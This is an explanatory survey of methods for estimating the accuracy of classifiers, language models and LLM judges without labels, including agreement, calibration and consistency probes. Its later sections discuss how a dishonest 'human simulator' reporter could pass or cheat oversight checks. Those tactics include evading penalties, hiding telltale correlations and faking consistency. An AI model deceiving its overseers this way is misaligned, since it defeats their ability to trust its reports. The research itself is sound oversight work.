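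Two views can be enough to estimate accuracy if the questions come from two populations. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, adapt the Hui-Walter method, which epidemiologists use to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Each view has a rate of false positives and a rate of false negatives, and each population has its own share of positives, which makes six unknowns. The four combinations of answers give three independent equations per population, or six in total. A company could apply this to programs from two suppliers, one of which produces more flawed programs than the other. But each view's error rates must be the same for both suppliers, and they won't be if one supplier's flaws are harder to spot. The equations still have two solutions, from which Slote and Lee choose the plausible one. Solving the equations also uses all the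 information in the answers, leaving none to test whether the two views are independent.

### Estimators that allow some dependence

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested the independence assumption on NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learning system, which sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as cities and rivers. Four classifiers used different evidence about each phrase: its spelling, the adjectives near it, the verbs near it, and other surrounding words. NELL's developers had tried to make such classifiers err independently. If they had succeeded, two classifiers would both be wrong about a phrase at a rate equal to the product of their error rates. The actual rate differed from that product by about eight times the product, on average. The three-view formula's estimates of error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points across 15 categories with about 20,000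 phrases each, and some fell outside the possible range.

Their alternative treats the joint error rate of every group of views as another unknown. Four views then have 15 unknown error rates but only 11 agreement equations, so many solutions fit. Of these, the method picks the one whose joint error rates are closest to what independence would predict. On NELL its estimates were off by 0.49 points on average, or 0.82 points with only 50 phrases per category, and it ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. It did worse on a second data set, in which classifiers used brain scans to determine which of two passages of a novel a person was reading. Its estimates there were off by 11 points on average with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

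Choosing the least dependent solution is a preference that the data may not support. With three views, if the three-view formula gives valid error rates, the method returns the same rates, because they match all the agreement rates without any dependence. Suppose three views are each wrong on 20% of questions. On half of those, a shared misconception makes all three wrong, and their remaining errors are independent. Each pair agrees on 82.2% of questions, and the method estimates each view's error rate at 9.9%. A fourth view of the same kind would hardly help, because all four would agree on 66.2% of questions, while four independent views with 9.9% error rates would agree on 66.0%.

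Steinhardt and Liang deal with dependence by adding a mediating variable, the finer variable mentioned earlier. People write the digit 4 in more than one way, and an unusual style could make several views fail together. The views may still be independent given both the digit and the style. The method then estimates losses for each style and adds them up for each digit. Similarly, two views that both miss subtle memory errors might be independent among programs with that kind of flaw. The views' outputs must contain enough information to distinguish the subclasses. A shared misconception still can't serve as the mediating variable, because it doesn't determine the true label. Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether error can be estimated when views remain partly dependent.

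Logical relations between questions also provide information about accuracy. A second paper by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), uses the fact that nothing is both a city and an animal. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. The paper combines such rules with the rule that a classifier's answer matches the truth unless it is making an error, and searches for the labels and error rates that violate the rules least.

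The table compares four of the methods tested on NELL. Each figure is the difference between a classifier's estimated and true error rates, in percentage points, summed over all the classifiers.

| Method | 15 categories, no constraints (4 classifiers) | 7 exclusive categories (6 classifiers) | 11 related categories (6 classifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the majority answer as correct | 0.5 | 23.8 | 30.3 |
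| Dawid and Skene | 7.1 | — | — |
| Minimizing dependence | 2.6 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Logical rules | 0.4 | 15.2 | 18.0 |

The logical method did best in every column. With constraints, its estimates were off by about 2.5 to 3 points per classifier. On all three data sets, treating the majority answer as correct was more accurate than minimizing dependence, which is a more elaborate calculation.

Constraints can also resolve the label-flip ambiguity. Every program with an exploitable flaw in its login code has an exploitable flaw, but some programs have exploitable flaws only elsewhere. If we reversed all the labels, those programs would count as having a flaw in their login code but no flaw overall, which is impossible. The rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it still holds when all the labels are reversed. An engineer's mistaken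 verdicts could also satisfy all of these rules.

### Language models as the views

Rozza and colleagues applied a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method to nine language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice, and sampled eight answers to each question from every model. The simplified version gives each model a single reliability and assumes that its wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect candidates. The researchers estimated the reliabilities without labels on half the questions, then used them to combine the models' answers on the other half.

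The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time. The same rule with reliabilities estimated from labeled questions scored 76.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A majority vote scored 63.0%, and the best single model scored 75.0%. Most of the gain over that model came from 120 arithmetic problems, where it was weak and some other models were strong.

The method was much worse at estimating how often its answers were right. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, but fewer than 77% were right. This is probably partly because it counts the same evidence more than once. It treats different models as independent, though Rozza and colleagues found that they shared wrong answers more often than independence predicts. It also counts eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. This repetition can push the top answer's probability toward 1 without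 changing which answer ranks first. A company could therefore use such a method to decide which model to trust more and still be badly misled about how likely an answer is to be right.

Other recent work applies these estimators to LLM judges, language models that grade the outputs of other models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's method on judges' yes-or-no verdicts and flags verdicts that may be wrong based on the remaining uncertainty about each label. It assumes conditional independence and resolves the label-flip ambiguity by following the majority of judges. Neither the assumption nor the majority rule will correct a mistake that most judges share.

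Judges share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ), where *K* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.39 for its nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2.

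Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use an Ising model to account for dependence between judges. The model gives each pair of judges a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote the same way. In the most flexible version, the couplings can depend on which of the two labels is true. The researchers used a form of EM to fit this version to the unlabeled verdicts of six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The fitted model was right on 90% of items in a test of whether a passage answers a question, 79% in a test of toxic comments and 68% in a test of news summaries. A weighted vote that assumes conditional independence was right on 82%, 72% and 61%.

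Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a vote that treats judges as independent can keep making errors however many judges take part, even if each judge is better than chance. For example, suppose that about 70% of judges vote "no" on a harmless comment. On toxic comments the judges follow one another, so 95% vote "yes" on four-fifths of these comments and 95% vote "no" on the rest. A rule that treats the votes as independent will misclassify that remaining fifth no matter how many judges we add. The best rule classifies a comment as toxic when nearly all the judges agree, whether on "yes" or "no", because they never agree that strongly on harmless comments. But the proof assumes that the rule already has the correct probabilities, and the researchers have not shown that fitting the model without labels will find them.

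The evidence that modeling dependence helps is mixed. Rozza and colleagues added a "lure" to their model, a wrong answer that attracts several models at once, and accuracy fell slightly. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors that influence many judges together, such as a preference for longer answers, and reports better combined scores than simple averaging gives. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which also estimates judges' reliability without labels, cautions that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases are gone.

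A small number of labels can provide much of the information these models are designed to infer. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labeled examples with 1,000 unlabeled ones. The method estimates the joint distribution of the classifiers' scores within each class, so it doesn't require the classifiers to be independent, and the labels identify which class is which. The tests covered medical records, online comments, molecules and text, including news articles sorted by language models. The method's estimates of accuracy and similar measures had errors 5.1 times smaller than estimates from the labels alone, and 2.4 times smaller than those of the next best method.

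Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set to measure judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a limited supply of labels is usually better used to correct the scores of a whole panel than to choose its most accurate members. These methods need labels for examples like the ones in question, and the company doesn't have those labels.

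Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them falls short of a required accuracy, even without labels or an assumption that their errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) considers every set of accuracies that is logically compatible with the judges' answers, including those in which their errors are correlated. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on 74% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 26%, so they can't both be more than 87% accurate. Agreement alone can't prove that either judge meets the required accuracy, because both could be wrong on every question where they agree.

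## Predicting accuracy from disagreement between trained networks

Neural networks trained separately usually share only some of their mistakes, although two classifiers could share all of them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained a network twice on the same labeled images, changing only the random initial weights or the order of the training images. They compared the two networks on new images without labels. The share of images on which the networks disagreed was close to the share that each one misclassified. For example, networks trained from different initial weights on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection misclassified 33.7% of new photographs and disagreed on 30.7%.

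Two networks' error rates don't determine how often they disagree. If each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% (if they make the same mistakes) to 20% (if they share none). Independent errors would produce 18% disagreement. Disagreement of 10% would mean that half of each network's mistakes are shared. An estimator that assumes independent errors would then put their error rate at about 5.3%, roughly half the true rate.

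### Calibration in place of independence

Suppose we train a network many times with different random seeds and record, for each question, the share of the resulting networks that answer "yes". This collection of networks, called an ensemble, is calibrated if the vote shares match how often each answer is right. For example, among all the questions to which 80% of the networks answer "yes", the true answer should be "yes" 80% of the time.

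On those questions, two networks picked at random disagree if the first answers "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. The probability is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

A random network is wrong with probability 0.2 on the 80% of questions where "yes" is right, and with probability 0.8 on the other 20%. Its expected error rate is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Now suppose "yes" is right only 60% of the time, although 80% of the networks still choose it. The expected error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.44. Disagreement stays at 0.32, because it depends only on the networks' answers. In general, if a share *q* of the networks answer "yes" and "yes" is right a share *p* of the time, then

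error − disagreement = (*q* − *p*)(2*q* − 1).

Error exceeds disagreement when the majority answer is right less often than the vote suggests.

This argument relies on a different kind of independence than co-training does. For any given question, two training runs give independent answers because their random seeds are independent. Researchers can guarantee this by choosing the seeds at random, but it isn't evidence of whether the answers are right. Calibration provides the link to the truth, as conditional independence does in the earlier methods.

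Jiang and colleagues also prove that the expected gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the ensemble's calibration error, which measures how far the vote shares are from the actual frequencies. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with calibration error measured on ensembles of 100 networks.

| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement | Largest gap that calibration error allows |
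|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 4.4 points |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 4.9 points |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 9.8 points |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 10.1 points |

Networks trained on the same images disagreed less often than they made errors, and their ensembles were less well calibrated. The theorem concerns averages over many training runs, but disagreement between a single pair of networks usually gave a good estimate of accuracy, for reasons Jiang and colleagues don't fully explain.

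The theorem also covers a single network that outputs probabilities. If a language model's probabilities were calibrated, two answers sampled from it would, on average, disagree as often as a single sampled answer would be wrong.

### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that this reasoning is circular. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself. This equals the true error rate if the ensemble's confidence is right on average, but checking that on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

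An ensemble calibrated on one set of data may not stay calibrated on another, so we can't skip the check by assuming that it will. Kirsch and Gal measured the calibration of an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using new CIFAR-10 images and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken pictures from a different collection. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, which are the images where an estimate of error matters most.

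In the same experiment, error continued to rise almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them leveled off even as calibration, the proposed explanation for their relationship, got worse. Jiang and colleagues had also found that disagreement and error were approximately equal under some changes of image style. They trained networks on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other styles. With pretrained networks, disagreement and error clearly differed for only three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say in advance when calibration will hold, but suggest that it may be safe to assume for data like the training data.

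### Agreement-on-the-line

A second method uses labels from familiar data to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. It builds on an earlier finding that when many models are tested on two data sets, such as ordinary photographs and foggy ones, a plot of their accuracy on one set against their accuracy on the other often falls close to a straight line. Finding that line directly from accuracy requires labels for both sets. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement rates between pairs of neural networks often lie on nearly the same line, so researchers can estimate it without labels for the second set.

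Both lines are straighter after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The transform sends 50% to 0 and 90% to about 1.28. The method first measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the shifted data, then fits a slope *a* and an intercept *b* to

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + *b*.

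The method then puts each network's accuracy on familiar data into the same equation. For CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the agreement rates gave a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network that was right on 90% of the original test photographs, the predicted accuracy on the new ones is therefore 81.4%, compared with 80.6% from the line fitted to the true accuracies.

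A more accurate version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the shifted data, and needs at least three networks. The table compares this version with two alternatives. The first sets a confidence threshold using labeled familiar data and estimates accuracy as the share of new answers above it. The second uses the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. Errors are in percentage points, and an R² of 1 means the agreement rates lie exactly on a line.

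| Shifted data | R² of agreement line | Error of line method | Error of confidence threshold | Error of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

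The method was less accurate on the last two data sets, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. Baek and colleagues regard it as an advantage that the two patterns break down together, because users can see from unlabeled data that agreement doesn't follow a line and distrust the estimate. But this check did not reveal a problem with CIFAR-10.2, where agreement followed an almost perfect line with a slope of 0.839, while the slope for accuracy was 0.768.

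In a larger comparison, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, including agreement-on-the-line, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. Most did well on artificial corruptions, such as added snow, but poorly on natural changes, such as a new location or population. Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial corruptions.

### Why the two lines can separate

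*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) works out when the lines should match in a simplified network, where the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The paper proves that disagreement follows an exact line if the network has more random features than training examples, training uses no regularization (a penalty on large weights), and the two networks have different random weights. The line for prediction error then has the same slope but can have a different intercept, in which case predictions from the disagreement line will be inaccurate. If the networks share their random weights and differ only in their training examples, disagreement doesn't follow a line.

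These results concern changes in the inputs. An input's correct label may also change, as when a harmless phrase becomes an insult. Disagreement can't reflect such a change, because calculating it doesn't involve labels. Lee and colleagues trained their simplified networks on the tissue images and on a small version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Disagreement followed a line on both, but error had no clear linear trend. Baek and colleagues had found no line for either quantity when they tested deep networks on the tissue images. A straight agreement line therefore doesn't always mean that accuracy follows it.

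The training procedure can also reduce disagreement. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that disagreement between two models trained on independent samples falls toward zero as the procedure combines more models, runs more rounds of boosting (adding small models that correct earlier ones) or searches over larger networks. If the labels in both samples contain the same systematic mistake, the two models can converge on it.

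### Tests on language models

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used disagreement to find individual errors rather than to estimate overall accuracy. One language model answers a question, and the researchers measure how improbable the answer's words are under a second model. They tested pairs drawn from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, this measure ranked wrong answers above right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

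The second model didn't have to be much more capable. When Qwen-7B checked answers from OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. Results on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, were mixed, and for some pairs the first model's own uncertainty predicted errors better. The method is meant to catch confident mistakes, but it can catch only those to which the second model assigns a low probability.

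*SupportCal* (2026) addresses calibration, which the theorem of Jiang and colleagues requires. It adjusts a language model's confidence without labels by comparing the model with its base model, the version before the final stages of training. A simpler approach uses only the questions on which the two versions agree, but this discards a lot of data. A typical pair disagreed on 28.9% of questions in a medical test and 46.7% in a mathematics test. Restoring about half of the discarded questions improved calibration, but restoring all of them with equal weight made it worse again. *SupportCal* instead gives each of these questions its own weight, and calibration kept improving as it restored more of them.

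Copies of one pretrained model pose a particular problem for agreement-on-the-line, because they start with the same knowledge and may keep the same misconceptions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that changing the seed during fine-tuning, a short period of further training, noticeably altered language models' answers to individual questions. Whether the copies vary in the way required for agreement-on-the-line to work depends on what is randomized. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three sources of variation in 450 fine-tuned copies of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

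In one test, the researchers fine-tuned copies of models to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and then estimated their scores on questions about Reddit posts. When the copies started with different random weights in a newly added output layer, the estimates were off by an average of 3.5% of the true score. The average error was 9.6% when only the order of the training data differed and 13.9% when each copy saw a different tenth of the data. In the latter two cases, agreement between the copies fell too little on the Reddit questions, which makes accuracy look too high.

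Combining models fine-tuned from different base models, including GPT, OPT and Llama, also worked well. The estimates for the Reddit questions were off by 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for the confidence threshold. But agreement did not reliably predict accuracy when the researchers tested different pretrained models without fine-tuning them, which is closer to how a company would question a current language model about a suspect program.

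### Errors that all the networks share

When every network gives the same wrong answer, their error rate rises but their disagreement rate does not. Suppose an ensemble is calibrated on 90% of questions, where its networks' error and disagreement rates are both 18%. On the other 10%, every network gives the same wrong answer. Overall, the disagreement rate is 16.2% and the error rate is 26.2%. Calibration across all the questions would rule this out, because it requires unanimous answers to always be right.

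Some methods try to expose shared errors by training additional models to disagree with the original. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, note that a second model often repeats the first one's mistakes, which makes the estimated accuracy too high. They train an ensemble, mark the questions on which it disagrees with the original model as likely errors, and train a new ensemble to disagree with the original model on those questions. Repeating this uncovers more errors. On the wildlife images, it reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with existing methods. Their guarantee holds only if, on the original model's remaining mistakes, the new networks are either correct or disagree with each other, so it doesn't cover a mistake that all of them make.

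Other researchers train a critic to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic can't disagree much, they infer that the model's accuracy on the new data is high. *ODD* (2025) tightens the resulting lower limit on accuracy by not training the critic to disagree where familiar and new data overlap. In the experiments in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the critic is a trainable layer added to the frozen original model, so it can disagree only by using differences that the original model's outputs preserve.

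*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, broadly trained model, on the grounds that evidence from only the model being tested becomes unreliable when the data change. The second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model being tested.

Agreement-on-the-line can tolerate shared errors if they affect accuracy and agreement in the same way on familiar and new data. The company with the suspect program has little reason to expect that. It could train several networks on programs that its engineers have labeled, then apply them to programs whose flaws the engineers can't detect. Suppose each network is right about 90% of the labeled programs and each pair agrees on 90%. Suppose also that 20% of the new programs have a kind of flaw that the engineers always labeled safe, so every network calls those programs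 safe. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 72% while agreement rises to 92%. Networks of differing quality would still produce an almost straight agreement line, and the method would estimate the accuracy of the networks in this example at 92%.

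## What agreement cannot identify

The networks in that example agree because they all learned the engineers' verdicts. A language model can simulate a persona, and the persona's opinions can give several views a shared target without extra training. Suppose three readings of a model, such as two prompts and a probe, all follow one persona's opinions, which are true on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Each reading differs from the persona's opinion on 10% of questions, independently of the others.

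Two readings agree when both report the opinion correctly or both misreport it, which happens on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). From these agreement rates, the three-view formula gives an estimated accuracy of 90% for each reading. Each reading is actually right on 66% of questions, because it correctly reports a true opinion on 63% and misreports a false one on 3%. All three readings agree on 73% of questions. If the formula's assumptions held, 99.9% of those unanimous answers would be right, but only 70% are.

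As with the earlier belief-driven prompts, the answers fit the independence assumption perfectly, and the agreement rates don't depend on how often the shared opinions are true. Such an estimator recovers whichever hidden variable makes the views independent, and its "accuracy" is how often each view matches that variable.

This can reverse the ranking of the views. Suppose we replace one of the three readings with an honest one that reports the truth 90% of the time. It agrees with each of the other two on 62.8% of questions, while they still agree with each other on 82%. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 90% for the two persona readings and 66% for the honest one, when the true figures are 66% and 90%. If we added a second honest reading, we could see from the agreement rates that the four views form two pairs. But both pairs would have the same agreement rates, so we couldn't tell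 which pair reports the truth.

### Two theorems about consistency

Requiring consistency as well as agreement is not enough to identify truth, because a probe can give perfectly opposite answers to a statement and its negation by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for contrast-consistent search. The method's loss is the squared gap between *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, plus the square of the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities the probe assigns to the statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

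Let *h* be any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0. For questions about whether programs are flawed, *h* could be 1 when the program has more than 500 lines and 0 otherwise. Consider a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*:

- The gap between *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is *h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)), which is 0.
- One of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0, so the smaller output is 0.
- The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is *h*.

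The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe classifies programs by length. A real probe's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

The second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly consistent. Any probe can be changed to give the same answers as any target classifier *g* without changing its consistency penalty. Where the probe's answer already matches *g*, its outputs stay the same. Everywhere else, *p*⁺ becomes 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ becomes 1 − *p*⁻. For example, a probe might output 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". Its two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes are 0.9 and 0.8, so it answers "yes". After the change, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, the estimates are 0.1 and 0.2, and the probe answers "no". The estimates differ by 0.1 in both cases, so the consistency penalty is the same.

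The confidence penalty needs a small correction because its original form rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. A probe forced to give the same output to every input would therefore do best at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues remove this bias by using the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. Replacing the original probe with the altered one only rearranges these four numbers, so the penalty doesn't change. Apart from exact ties at 0.5, the altered probe gives the answers of *g* at the same loss as the original.

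Label-flip ambiguity is the special case in which we reverse every answer. The theorem covers reversing the answers to any subset of the questions, so with ten questions, 1,024 classifiers have the same loss, rather than two.

### Which features training favors

These probes exist, but training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to express them. A linear probe can classify programs by length only if the activations encode length or if it can memorize the answers. Memorizing is easy when there are few questions. If a layer has 4,096 activations and there are 1,000 contrast pairs, a linear probe can usually fit almost any pattern of answers. We could expose a memorized pattern by checking whether the probe stays consistent on new questions, but a probe that tracked program length would pass that check.

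The prompt, the training algorithm and the language model determine which feature the probe learns. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these will favor knowledge. They compare their result to earlier work on "disentangled" representations, which found that learning to separate the underlying factors in data seems to require supervision or built-in assumptions. The theorems are compatible with the high accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported, but they show that the consistency rule alone can't explain it. We therefore can't use the rule alone to predict whether that accuracy will carry over to questions that nobody can check.

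### Simulated beliefs

Adding logical rules would eliminate many irrelevant features. For a long program, a probe that tracked program length would classify both "this program is flawed and written in Python" and "this program is flawed and not written in Python" as true. A rule about "and" would exclude this probe, because the two statements can't both be true.

No set of logical rules can single out the truth. Ten logically unrelated statements can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. Each combination determines the truth of every compound statement built from the ten, without contradiction, but only one combination is correct. The laws of probability have the same limitation, because any probabilities for the 1,024 combinations that add up to one satisfy those laws.

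A language model is likely to represent some of the incorrect combinations, because people believe them. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to simulate other agents' beliefs, and those beliefs will have the same consistency properties as any others. A method that adds new consistency rules could therefore still find a simulated agent's beliefs instead of the model's own.

Real people contradict themselves, so strict consistency rules might exclude a simulation of a careless engineer. They would be less useful against a simulation of a careful expert who has been misled about one fact, because everything the expert infers from that fact could be consistent.

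Burns, the lead author of the contrast-consistent search paper, has argued that the number of truth-like features is probably small. A model reading an ordinary statement may benefit from representing whether the statement is true and whether a person would think so. It benefits less from representing whether a particular celebrity would think so, unless the prompt mentions that celebrity. Researchers could find one consistent feature, then look for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a complete list. Picking the right feature from a list of eight takes only three bits of information, and picking it from a list of 1,024 takes only ten.

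Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list would be short. Language models can represent many features, and a model can better predict internet text by tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, as well as various superstitions.

The company would still have to choose from even a short list, and its engineers' labels can't distinguish the truth from the engineers' own verdicts. Burns proposed using questions on which people have no opinion. A feature for what a person would say should give a probability near 50% on such questions, while the model's own belief could be confident. The company could try this with programs that its engineers can't understand. This would help rule out a feature for the typical engineer's verdict, but not one for the verdict of a simulated expert who is always sure of finding a flaw.

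### Reporters that pass the checks

The Alignment Research Center has looked for ways around this problem by considering what a dishonest reporter would have to do to pass a given check. The honest reporter is the direct translator, and the dishonest one is the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest was to train many reporters with different data or random seeds and keep those that agree with the rest. The center objected that this helps only if some reporters are already direct translators, and that if training favors human simulators, the selection will favor them more. Suppose seven of ten reporters are human simulators and three are direct translators. When a theft leaves no trace on camera, each simulator agrees with six of the other nine reporters and each translator with only two, so selecting for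 agreement removes the honest reporters.

Christiano and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite rule for practical use. They would train a variety of reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases is probably doing something like simulating a person, so a report of danger that a person would have missed deserves attention even if most reporters disagree. This argument fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for differing from the others. The rule also works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering.

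We could also penalize reporters that give plausible answers with many different prediction models. A human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with almost any model that predicts footage. A direct translator depends on the details of one prediction model. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a different model.

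But a human simulator could get around the penalty by storing a description of the intended prediction model and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. Storing the description takes little space if the model is simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a low-level physics simulation, which may track a huge number of atoms but apply the same few laws to all of them.

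### Consistency across many situations

A human simulator considers each situation separately, so its answers might form odd patterns across situations. Christiano and colleagues describe an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the security system stops the theft. Some of the system's action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. This looks harmless to people, but it can corrupt nearby memory and is the first step in tampering with the camera. For these sequences, the prediction model assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to stopping the robber. People would assign 1% to each.

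The diamond will therefore look safe in about 50% of these cases, although people would expect about 2%. The two reporters explain those cases differently:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | Well under 1% |

The direct translator's figures are what we would expect if tampering and safety were independent. When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator answers like a person who considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations. It rarely reports both, because either is enough to explain the footage. If its two answers were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases. A training process could penalize this strange negative correlation.

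A more elaborate simulator could look for correlations that would seem suspicious and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. A model only slightly better than the human one might reveal enough of these errors that the simulator wouldn't need to run the full prediction model many times. If the human model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the prediction model a trillion times *N*, the simulator could run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a direct translator.

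Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they say their argument is far from watertight, and they think some check might make honesty much easier than cheating.

A related proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the prediction model's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a complete possible world that fits the footage. It answers every question as if that world were real, so its answers vary with the internal state and are consistent with one another.

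Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about examining the reasons for consistency. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the prediction model has to represent a coherent world to make good forecasts. A human simulator gives consistent answers by searching for a story that fits the footage. If we could trace the cause, consistency would be strong evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second, where the search would have produced it anyway. They did not have a precise definition of a reason or a method for finding reasons.

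### Agreement among witnesses

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human witnesses. The debate grew out of coherentism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes as the theory that a belief is justified if it coheres with a set of beliefs. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable.

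*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses the example of a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose each witness names the real criminal half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises to 50%. If two do so independently, it rises to 90%, and if three do, to 98.8%. Two witnesses who are each wrong half the time can therefore provide strong evidence when they agree, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

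This depends on the witnesses being credible and independent. If each picks a suspect at random, the probability that they are right when they agree is still 10%. If both repeat the same newspaper, which is right half the time, the probability stays at 50% however many of its readers testify. The three persona readings are like witnesses who read the same newspaper. Each is somewhat credible, at 66% accuracy, but their agreement mostly reflects the persona's views.

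Whether witnesses need individual credibility for their agreement to count as evidence depends on how they are related. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* notes that the argument against combining witnesses who have no credibility of their own assumes conditional independence. Without that assumption, agreement can be evidence even if neither witness's report is evidence alone. For example, two witnesses might each say "yes" half the time, whatever the truth, but always match when a claim is true and always differ when it is false. Two "yes" answers would then prove the claim, even though one alone would be worthless. To rely on this with language models, we would need a reason to think that the views match more often when the shared answer is true. A persona that affects true and false answers alike provides no such reason.

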